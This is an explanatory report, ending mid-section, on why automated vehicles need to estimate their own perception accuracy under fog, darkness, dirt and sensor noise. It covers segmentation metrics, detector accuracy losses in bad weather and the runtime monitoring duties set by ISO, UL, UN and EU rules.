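# Confidence awareness in highly automated driving: why a vehicle must know how well it perceives when its sensor input is distorted

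## Background: how a vehicle perceives, and why its accuracy is unknown on the road

In highly automated driving, a system does the whole driving task within set conditions, without constant human supervision. It depends on neural networks that turn sensor data into a description of the road, such as where the lane runs, which shapes are cars and whether someone is standing at the kerb. Before release, engineers measure the accuracy of these networks by comparing their output with correct answers that people have drawn by hand. If low sun, fog, a dirty lens or a failing sensor alters the data after release, the network still produces a complete description in the same format. The vehicle has no direct way to tell how much of it is wrong, because nobody has drawn the correct answers for comparison.

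Bär, Klingner and colleagues therefore conclude in *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder* that the vehicle should estimate its actual accuracy while it drives, and that engineers should stop assuming that its laboratory accuracy still holds. Confidence awareness is the general name for a system's ability to estimate, during operation, how reliable its perception is.

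### Who notices when perception fails

How much this matters depends on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's reference document on the subject, sorts driving systems into six levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation, and a Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver supervises it, looks out for objects and events, and takes over immediately when necessary. If glare blinds the camera of a Level 2 car, the design counts on a human who can still see. (Whether such a system detects its own degradation can matter all the same, as the US investigation of Tesla illustrates.)

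At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising. The system must then determine whether it is about to leave its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for) and whether a failure affects its driving. In either case it must ask the driver to take over, early enough for them to respond. At Level 4 no one has to respond, and the system must reach a safe state by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

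SAE International describes these roles and imposes no requirements. But the Level 3 and Level 4 roles depend on the system detecting when it needs help, since otherwise it cannot ask for help or stop. A camera in steady drizzle is not broken, and drizzle may be well within the operational design domain, so neither a hardware self-test nor a weather rule would be expected to trigger. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in monitors that check operating conditions, which can miss network failures that occur while every condition is within its limits.

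### Sensors, segmentation and detection

Most automated vehicles combine up to three types of sensor. A camera records colour and texture, so it is the main sensor for identifying a traffic light's colour or a lane marking, and for telling a person from a post. It needs light and does not measure distance directly. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. It works both by day and in darkness, but fog droplets and snowflakes also return echoes. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way to measure distance and relative speed. It copes well with fog and rain but produces a much coarser picture.

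A network receives a camera image of height H and width W as a grid of H × W pixels, each with three colour values, conveniently scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Two tasks turn this grid into information a vehicle can use for planning. Object detection draws a box around each car, bus or pedestrian and gives it a class and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement, car or person. For each pixel, the segmentation network computes a probability for every class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and selects the class with the highest probability. Segmentation gives the shape of the drivable surface, which boxes cannot. However poor the image is, the network still assigns a class to every pixel.

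### Ground truth and how to score against it

Ground truth is the correct answer for an image. For segmentation it is a map, usually drawn by people, that gives the true class of each pixel. Drawing one is slow, and bad weather makes it slower. Annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a standard collection of clear-weather street scenes. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and each took 3.3 hours to annotate. For *MUSES* (2024), a dataset with several sensors, labelling 2,500 images took 11,827 hours, and the hardest images took eight hours and forty minutes each.

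The camera used for the ACDC images recorded 30 frames a second, so it could record roughly 356,000 more frames in the time it takes to label one. Some regions of the images are also indiscernible to a human. The annotators resolved many of them by consulting the surrounding video and a second photograph of the same place in clear weather. A vehicle in fog has no clear-weather photograph of the present moment, so a careful passenger could not supply the missing labels even with unlimited time.

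In the laboratory, where labels exist, the usual accuracy measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, count three sets of pixels: true positives (TP), which the network correctly gave to the class; false positives (FP), which it gave to the class wrongly; and false negatives (FN), which belong to the class but which it missed. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

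and mIoU is the average of this value over all classes.

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, of which 90 show road and 10 show a person. The network labels 6 of the person pixels correctly and the other 4 as road. It also labels 2 road pixels as person. The IoU is 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 50% for the person class and 88 / (88 + 4 + 2) = 93.6% for road. The mIoU is the average of the two, 71.8%. The share of pixels labeled correctly is 94%, even though the network missed 4 of the 10 person pixels, because most of the image is road. Averaging over classes reduces the effect of the road's size, but the mIoU alone does not show that the person class accounts for most of the shortfall.

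Engineers can compute the mIoU over many images either by pooling the pixel counts of the whole dataset or by calculating an mIoU for each image and averaging the results. When Bär and colleagues tested a compact segmentation network on undistorted Cityscapes images, the pooled score was 73.0% and the per-image average was 61.4%. Published results normally use the pooled score, but a vehicle needs the per-image score because it has to act on the current image.

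### How input becomes distorted

Distorted input is sensor data that differs from the clean data engineers used to build the network. Its causes fall into four groups, and each changes the image's pixel values differently.

Weather and lighting alter the light that reaches the camera. Fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken it, which lowers contrast and makes distant objects fade first. *LiDSeg* (2026), a paper on segmentation in bad weather, describes this effect as roughly multiplicative and similar across the colour channels. Darkness compresses the image into a narrow range of low values, where the camera's own noise becomes visible. Low sun drives the values in one part of the image to their maximum, erasing the detail there. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) imitates these effects to create training images, lowering the global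 contrast and adding white for haze, painting particles and streaks for snow, and placing bright blobs at random for glare.

Dirt or water on the lens can distort part of an image and leave the rest intact. A water drop blurs what lies behind it, while mud hides it completely. A measure of overall image quality can therefore be high even when the hidden part contains a cyclist.

Sensor noise and faults arise in the electronics. In the laboratory, researchers often simulate them with Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every value, or with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a few random values to pure black or white.

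The last group is deliberate perturbation, in which an attacker calculates which direction of change in each input value will most increase the network's error, then shifts the values that way. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and tends to increase the error more. The altered image can look almost unchanged to a person.

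Researchers compare such distortions by their strength, the root mean square change per pixel value. Subtract the clean image from the distorted one, square every difference, take the average and then the square root:

ε = √( average of (distorted value − clean value)² )

Camera values usually come in 256 steps, so authors often write ε as a fraction of 255. A strength of 16/255 means a typical change of 16 steps. Two distortions of equal strength can still be very different. According to the formulas in the supplement to *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, salt-and-pepper noise at 16/255 drastically changes only about 1.6% of the values, while FGSM at the same strength changes every value by 16 steps. Consistent with this, Bär and colleagues found that mIoU depends heavily on the type of distortion as well as its strength.

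Accuracy therefore cannot be inferred from distortion strength alone. Distortion strength can also be calculated only in the laboratory, because the calculation requires the clean image. An image taken in real fog has no clear version that matches it pixel for pixel, so much of the precise evidence on estimating accuracy concerns artificial noise and attacks, while the effects of weather are harder to measure.

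### How far accuracy falls outside clear weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They then tested the detectors, without adaptation, on other clear images from BDD100K and on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC. Their score, mAP50, counts a detected box as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union with the hand-drawn box exceeds 0.5. The score combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), and averages over the four classes car, bus, truck and person.

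| Detector | mAP50 in clear weather | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67% | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The losses are relative to each detector's own clear-weather score, so YOLO11m fell at night from 68% to about 32%.

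Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but the bad-weather images also come from a different country, Switzerland, and a different camera. The test included no clear-weather images from ACDC as a control, so these differences may explain part of the drop. The class averages are also uncertain, because each class counts for a quarter of the score, yet the night images contain just 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. Trucks, the class with the fewest examples, show the largest losses at night, 73% to 91%.

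The scores for cars and people are a more reliable guide. At night they fell by 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people, depending on the detector. In fog, the score for people fell by 9% to 13% for all five detectors, even where the overall change was zero.

YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the images by day and 36% at night. Its precision on people hardly changed, from 75% to 74%, so the boxes it drew at night were about as trustworthy as those it drew by day. The missed people matter for confidence awareness because an object that a detector misses leaves no entry in the output, and so has no confidence score that could be low.

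Segmentation accuracy drops as well. In 2021 Sakaridis and colleagues took a network trained on clear Cityscapes scenes, tested it on ACDC and obtained an mIoU of 38.0%. In *Semantic Prism* (2026), three newer networks, also trained only on Cityscapes, reached 46.5%, 48.4% and 49.7% on the ACDC validation images. These scores are still only about half of what a perfect segmentation would get.

### Why robust training does not settle the matter

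Training on bad-weather data helps up to a point. The models in *LiDSeg* that trained on all four ACDC conditions still score lowest on the night images, at 54.9% to 56.0%.

The more serious difficulty is that good results on one set of bad-weather images do not guarantee good results on the next. Xu and colleagues entered a 2026 competition on segmenting outdoor scenes in blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare. SegFormer-B5, a large network trained for the task, scored 65.7% on validation images, which developers use to choose between models, but only 49.9% on 38 new scenes. A smaller network with a more careful training recipe scored 66.4% on validation and 59.9% on the new scenes, so the recipe cut the drop from 15.8 points to 6.5. Before release, a developer has only the validation scores, which differ by 0.7 points, and could not tell from them that one network would score ten points lower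 than the other on new scenes.

The competition used fixed cameras, so both results probably overstate how well the methods would work in driving. Each scene came with several frames in different weather, and the method averaged its predictions across them. A moving car passes a scene only once, in whatever weather there is. Another team's entry, *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), observes that even large pre-trained models often degrade severely in rain, fog and snow.

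Training on more simulated bad weather does not always improve results. When Xu and colleagues applied artificial weather to half of the clean training images, validation mIoU rose from 65.7% to 66.4%, but when they applied it to all of them, mIoU fell to 64.5%. Adding a stage to restore the image before segmentation also made the results worse.

Bär and colleagues list the available defences as making the network more robust, detecting distorted data and removing the distortion. They point out that none of these can guarantee performance within safe bounds. One reason is that training improves average performance over the distortions developers thought to include, while safety depends on individual frames, including those with a combination of spray, dusk and oncoming headlights that no dataset contains. Robust training reduces the number of frames the network perceives poorly, but it does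 not identify those frames when they occur.

### Three things a vehicle might estimate

A vehicle trying to judge its own perception as it drives could estimate whether the input is unusual, whether the network is uncertain, or how accurate the output is. These are three different things, though engineers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

Out-of-distribution detection raises an alarm when the current image differs too much from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a poor substitute for detecting errors. In its example, a network classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.7% accuracy. As the images are brightened in three steps, accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images should count as unusual. An alarm that starts at the first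 step would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one at that step, while an alarm that starts at the second would miss all the errors made at the first. Errors also occur on images that are not unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, notes that the training data often contain examples the network gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues think it is better to identify the inputs on which a particular network is correct, which they call its scope. Different networks have different scopes, even for the same images and weather. Their experiments concern image classification, but the argument also applies to driving. A network may make no errors in an orange-lit tunnel that looks like nothing in its training data, yet miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on an ordinary evening, even though the pedestrian resembles examples in that data.

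Uncertainty is a property of the network's output. A network is uncertain about a pixel if it assigns probabilities of 51% to road and 49% to pavement, but not if it assigns 99% and 1%. Uncertainty comes closer to what a vehicle needs because it concerns the network itself. However, it only measures how strongly the output favours one class, and a network can strongly favour the wrong one. *Semantic Prism* reports confident errors on ACDC images that receive a low risk even from a purpose-built risk score.

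Performance prediction estimates the accuracy score the network would get on the current image if ground-truth labels were available. For segmentation, the estimate is a number, such as an mIoU of 60%, because hardly any output is right in every pixel and a yes-or-no verdict would be of little use. Researchers can check the estimate against the true value in the laboratory. If the true value is 52%, the prediction was 8 percentage points too high. On the road, where that check is impossible, the vehicle has to predict mIoU from another quantity that it can compute from its own data and that rises and falls with mIoU.

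## What safety standards and regulations require

A vehicle that can predict its own accuracy is not necessarily required to do so. Regulators write rules about failures, detection ranges and operating conditions, not mIoU, so the case for performance prediction rests partly on a safety argument and partly on how one interprets those rules.

### Why the system itself has to notice

Perception errors can cause harm, and distorted input makes them more likely. No test programme covers every distortion, so some harmful errors will first occur on the road. If no human is supervising, the system has to detect them itself. Each step of this argument is broadly right but needs qualifying.

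Many perception errors are harmless, such as labeling a patch of sky as a building. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, give the example of the road surface, where slight roughness affects only comfort but a large pothole affects safety. They propose deriving requirements from a hazard analysis that considers what crash an error could cause in each driving situation. An accuracy score averaged over the whole image, such as mIoU, is only loosely related to the harm that errors could cause.

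The link between distortion and error also varies. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost half or more of their overall accuracy at night but almost none in fog. A fixed list of bad conditions therefore only roughly indicates how well a particular network is working.

The limits of testing are easier to quantify. Ten influences on an image, such as rain, sun angle and dirt on the lens, with five grades each, give 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million combinations before any traffic appears. Driving a long way does not solve this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative safety target. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that r is below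 the target, a manufacturer needs

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

without a single death. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years, and the result would be an average over whatever weather they met. It would reveal little about wet roads at dusk with a dirty lens. Simulation is much faster, but it contains only the distortions that its developers thought to model.

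A manufacturer can reduce the problem by restricting the operational design domain, for instance to dry daylight. The vehicle must then detect when it is no longer in those conditions, and mud or a noisy sensor can still distort the image even when it is.

The EU regulation allows a Level 4 vehicle to have a remote operator who can order it to stop, and it gives passengers a way to request a stop. The remote operator may not drive the vehicle, and neither the operator nor the passengers have to watch the road continuously.

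Together, these requirements imply that the system must either detect when its perception has become too poor for the current driving or be designed so that this never happens. This is a weaker duty than having to calculate an accuracy score.

### Could robustness or redundancy replace the estimate?

Some engineers would rather make the network accurate enough in every condition the vehicle can meet, so that an estimate of its accuracy would add nothing. But to show that the network is that accurate, a manufacturer would have to test every relevant distortion, which raises the same problem of test coverage.

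Redundancy is a stronger alternative, because a second sensor can work when the first does not. How much it helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in ten in dense fog, and that 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in such fog. Overall, each sensor misses about one pedestrian in 500. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian in about 4 encounters per million. But fog impairs both at once. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 101 encounters per million, about 25 times as often, and nearly all of these misses happen in fog.

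The system also has to combine data from its sensors. If the LiDAR detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the cautious rule is to brake, which requires no estimate of either sensor's reliability. But fog droplets also produce LiDAR echoes, and a car that brakes for every echo endangers the traffic behind it. Any less cautious rule gives one sensor more weight than the other, and the right weights change with the conditions.

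Redundancy may well be enough for some vehicles. A parking system that drives slowly through a lit garage and stops for any echo hardly needs an accuracy estimate. To rely on redundancy alone at motorway speed, the manufacturer would have to show that no condition in the operational design domain impairs all the sensors together, which is a milder form of the coverage problem. Redundancy makes a wrong estimate less serious, but on its own it is not a convincing reason to leave the estimate out.

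### What the voluntary standards cover

ISO, the international standards organisation, and UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, publish the main safety standards in this field. Compliance is voluntary, but the standards gain force when manufacturers write them into contracts with suppliers, or when a court or an approval authority treats them as the state of the art.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could arise, and how well the people involved could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be and how thoroughly the system must detect faults. The standard applies to faults such as a camera that stops delivering frames or a memory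 error that corrupts the network.

*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) follows the terminology of ISO 26262, in which a fault can lead to degradation (reduced performance) or failure (loss of the function). Fog is not a fault, because nothing is broken. On a strict reading, an intact camera and network that overlook a pedestrian in fog have therefore neither degraded nor failed.

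ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise because the design is inadequate, even though every component works as designed. A triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour, for example low sun directly behind a pedestrian. Developers look for triggering conditions, assess the risk, and then improve the function, restrict its use or arrange for a driver to take over. They must also argue that the risk from undiscovered hazardous scenarios is acceptably small, and they keep looking for such scenarios after release. They can also have the vehicle detect poor perception while driving, but the standard does not require this of every system.

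ISO/PAS 8800:2024 builds on both standards for AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard and a limited lifetime. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing and the argument that the finished component is safe, and one clause deals with measures during operation. Monitoring during operation can mean that a manufacturer collects data from its fleet and improves the network months later, or that a component in the vehicle flags a bad frame within a fraction of a second. Only the in-vehicle component can act in time to protect a pedestrian already in front of the vehicle.

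UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. If one claim is that the network finds 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres in rain, the manufacturer needs a measurement in service that would reveal a lower figure. This comes close to requiring a performance estimate, although the manufacturer may compile the indicator from a fleet over many months.

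Schubert and colleagues also cite SAE J3016, the taxonomy of driving automation levels, for the need to monitor how well the driving system performs during operation. J3016 describes this monitoring but does not require it, because it is a set of definitions.

### UN Regulation 157: perception measured in metres

In countries with type approval, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, so regulations are binding, unlike standards. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have separated carriageways and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. As in Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must remain available. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), 59 contracting parties were applying the regulation when the UN's vehicle forum adopted a later supplement,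 which deals mainly with lane changes and the system's status after a restart.

Regulation 157 contains the clearest existing duty to estimate perception performance, expressed as detection range, the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target. The manufacturer declares a forward range of at least 46 metres for speeds up to 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. While driving, the system must continuously check for failures, check its detection range and adapt its maximum speed to the current range. If heavy rain cut the range from 150 to 90 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h would probably have to slow to about 100 km/h, based on these figures. The manufacturer must have strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten the range, and the authority's technical experts assess these strategies.

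To obey these rules, a car must estimate its current detection range without ground truth. In the regulation's example of a self-check, the system confirms that it has detected an object at or beyond the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. This is weak evidence of the current range, because detecting a lorry at 150 metres in sunshine does not show how far the camera can see in a cloudburst half an hour later. The check also registers only detections, so a car that the system overlooks at 80 metres leaves the same record as an empty road.

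Range does not capture every kind of error either. A network can detect something at 120 metres but misclassify it, or lose track of a motorcycle at 30 metres. Regulation 157 has a separate provision for such cases, under which a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event". This provision uses "should" where most of the regulation uses "shall", but the manufacturer must still describe its design strategies and demonstrate their safety.

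The regulation lists bad weather among the unplanned events that require a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event and escalate it after four seconds at the latest. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, bringing the car to a standstill with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The system may start the manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation.

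These limits imply, though the regulation does not say so, that perception must remain usable for at least ten seconds after the system detects a problem, because the system continues to drive during that time. An alarm that sounds only when the camera is already blind therefore comes too late. However, the time limits start only at detection. The regulation requires continuous checking but does not limit how many seconds the system may take to detect that its perception has deteriorated.

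### EU rules for vehicles without a driver

Regulation 2022/1426 is binding and applies directly in all member states. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as automated parking. Its definition of operational safety closely resembles the subject of ISO 21448. It lists missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as sources of hazards "without system faults", so a manufacturer cannot argue that weather is outside the safety assessment.

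The system must recognise the conditions of its operational design domain, including rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. It must anticipate leaving the domain and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer must document how the vehicle stays safe when dust, water, ice or bad weather affects the system's performance. The European Commission adds that the vehicle must meet the requirements for some collision scenarios, including those where another vehicle cuts in, "independently of environmental conditions".

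The most relevant provision, which is also the most ambiguous, requires the system to "evaluate its ability to fulfil the entire" driving task. This seems to call for confidence awareness, but the provision appears under the heading of failure scenarios, which the regulation defines as failures of components. On a narrow reading, the duty does not apply while the hardware and software are intact. However, the same part of the regulation requires the system to detect malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines to include unintended behaviour of a component with respect to its design intent. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog that its developers designed it to handle would seem to qualify. The broad reading is better because it fits the definition of operational safety, but an approval authority could defend either.

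The manufacturer does not have to use a particular method under either reading. The regulation's examples of acceptable designs are fallback to a partial system, a separate backup, different systems for the same function, and limits on automated driving. A manufacturer that relied on redundancy could therefore seek approval without any performance estimate, provided that its safety argument was sound.

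In practice, these rules still cover relatively few vehicles. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds safety rules so that the limit can be lifted for automated valet parking, where the maximum speed is 30 km/h.

### Does the AI Act require monitoring in vehicles?

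*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), a paper on detecting the errors of object detectors, states that the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 "explicitly call for run-time monitoring mechanisms in safety-critical AI systems". This is misleading about the AI Act when the AI is in a car. It is a fair summary of ISO/PAS 8800 if one adds that the specification is voluntary and leaves the choice of mechanism to the developer.

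Under Article 2 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval. One of these laws, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), is the legal basis for the rules on fully automated vehicles. The AI Act amends it to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for automated vehicles.

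The AI Act's influence is therefore indirect. Even its high-risk requirements cover matters such as automatic logging, appropriate accuracy and robustness, and human overseers who can spot anomalies. A component that predicts perception errors frame by frame would be one way to support these requirements, but the Act does not prescribe it. The Commission wrote Regulation 2022/1426 two years before the AI Act existed, and the recitals of the 2026 amendment cite parking technology and UN rules as reasons for the changes, without mentioning the Act. For now, car manufacturers' duties in this area come from vehicle law.

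### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum voted for a broader regulation on 24 June 2026, but legally it is still a draft. Reports such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describe it as approved or adopted because of that vote. In its notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object to what would become Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. A companion document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries such as the United States that do not use type approval.

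The new regulation takes a different approach from Regulation 157. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explains in the session records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a technology that is changing quickly, but the evidence for a performance estimate, or for doing without one, will depend heavily on what individual manufacturers submit and what authorities accept.

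A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify which performance issues a manufacturer has to report as an unreasonable risk. These would include degradations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared operational design domain, when they result from events that pose an unreasonable risk or go beyond acceptable degradation. If perception deteriorates unnoticed and no crash follows, the manufacturer may have no record to report, so such a duty would give manufacturers a practical reason to build in better detection.

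### Stating the requirement as uncertainty

The regulations state in fairly general terms what a system must achieve. Czarnecki and Salay propose a way to make the part about perception more precise. They start from the science of measurement, in which the true value of a quantity is generally unknown. Engineers who measure a length therefore state the uncertainty of the result rather than its accuracy. The uncertainty is the spread of values that the true length could reasonably have, and engineers estimate it from what they can observe. A car on the road also lacks the true values of what it perceives, so it too must estimate its uncertainty from what it can observe.

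Perceptual uncertainty, in this sense, is the system's limited knowledge of the true state of its surroundings after it has perceived them. For a pedestrian, it could take the form of a probability for each possibility, such as standing still, walking, or not being there. This is broader than the uncertainty in a network's output because it can also reflect test results showing how often the network is wrong in similar conditions.

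A safety requirement would name the facts the system must perceive and set limits for each driving scenario. It would specify a detection range, a bound on the uncertainty and a bound on the time taken. Czarnecki and Salay list seven factors that affect whether a system stays within such bounds. Three belong to development:

- how clearly the developers have defined a concept such as "pedestrian"
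- how well the training and test scenarios cover it
- how consistently people have labelled the data

They think developers should also assess the other four in operation:

- how much the scene itself hides, for example through distance, darkness or obstruction
- the properties of the sensors, such as their noise and calibration
- what the trained network has and has not learned
- whether the current situation resembles those in the training data

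An alarm for unusual input would address only the last of these four factors. The proposal is a position paper without experiments or numerical bounds, and Czarnecki and Salay leave open how to combine the factors into one figure. A developer could therefore assess all four and still not know whether the chance of missing a pedestrian is 1% or 10%.

Schubert and colleagues, who approach the problem through system design, use the term self-perception for the process by which a vehicle determines its own internal state, including how well its functions are working. They cite the engineer Maurer, who argued that in vehicles without human supervision, each function must supply measures of its own quality so that the system can monitor its performance. On this view, a perception network that outputs only a map of the road is incomplete, because the route-planning component also needs a measure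 of the map's reliability.

Schubert and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. Safety engineers decide that the probability of a missed detection is the critical performance indicator. The vehicle cannot measure this directly, so the specialists who built the perception function propose substitutes it can measure, such as the weather, the time of day, the vehicle's speed and disagreement between several networks. Schubert and colleagues recommend combining the safety engineers' top-down analysis of the hazard with the specialists' bottom-up analysis of how their function is known to fail. They recommend doing this early, because the choice of indicators affects which sensors, processors and data connections the vehicle needs. They developed the process in a German research project with four prototype vehicles. It helps engineers choose substitutes but does not show that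 any of them tracks the real rate of missed detections, which has to be tested empirically.

### A set of requirements that can be checked

Together, the texts cover more than their critics might expect, but they leave out the figures a tester would need. The table separates what the two regulations in force state from what a tester has to infer to test a performance estimate.

| Question | Stated in the regulations | Inferred |
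|---|---|---|
| What does the system estimate? | Its detection range (United Nations); the conditions of its operational design domain and its ability to drive (European Commission) | The chance of missing or misjudging an object that matters for safety, by class and distance |
| How accurately? | No figure for the estimate; an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for the whole system (European Commission) | Declared limits for missed alarms and false alarms, and for how far an estimate may exceed the true accuracy |
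| In which conditions? | Rain, snow, fog, light and time of day; documented measures for dust, water and ice (European Commission) | Combinations of these, plus sensor noise and deliberate manipulation, including cases inside the operational design domain |
| How fast? | Continuous self-checks; a transition demand upon detection, escalation within 4 seconds, a minimal risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds at the earliest (United Nations) | A maximum time from the loss of performance to its detection |
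| What follows? | Lower speed or a transition demand (United Nations); a minimal risk manoeuvre (both) | Thresholds, fixed before release, that link each level of estimated performance to a response |

A manufacturer that relies on a performance estimate should be able to show that it satisfies the inferred entries, but these are not law, and a manufacturer could meet the regulations in another way. The missed-alarm limit matters most, because an overly optimistic estimate leaves the vehicle driving at full speed on bad information.

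Checking that limit takes a fair amount of data. Suppose a manufacturer declares that its system fails to flag at most 5% of the frames in which its network misses a person in the vehicle's path. A tester who wants 95% confidence in that figure needs at least 59 such frames, and the system must flag every one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the system fails to flag five of 100 such frames, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The frames must also come from separate situations, since 59 consecutive images of one pedestrian in one shower amount to little more than a single test. The tester needs enough of these frames for each condition in the table, with ground truth for every one.

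## Why a network's own confidence is not enough

The estimate of perception quality that needs the least extra computation is the probability the network already assigns to each pixel label and detected box. A vehicle could slow down when these probabilities fall. This works only if they fall whenever the network starts making mistakes, and with distorted input they often do not.

### From raw scores to probabilities

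At each pixel, a segmentation network first computes a raw score for every class, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the class probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose, as an invented example with only three classes, that a pixel shows a pedestrian's dark coat.

| | Road | Pavement | Person |
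|---|---|---|---|
| Score in clear weather | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability in clear weather | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Score in fog | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in fog | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Fog has turned the coat into a smooth grey patch that resembles asphalt, so the score for road rises. The network now gives the wrong class a higher probability than it gave the right class in clear weather. The formula does not account for whether the patch is clear enough to judge.

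Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* that adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of −3, −8 and −7 therefore also give road 97.6%. Low scores for every class can be a sign that the pixel resembles none of them, so some detectors of unusual input use the overall level.

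### What calibrated confidence means

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that pixels labelled with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and weight each gap by the number of predictions in the bin:

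ECE = sum over all bins of (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 pixels and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 10 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 33 to 67% | 20 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 67 to 100% | 70 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.5 percentage points.

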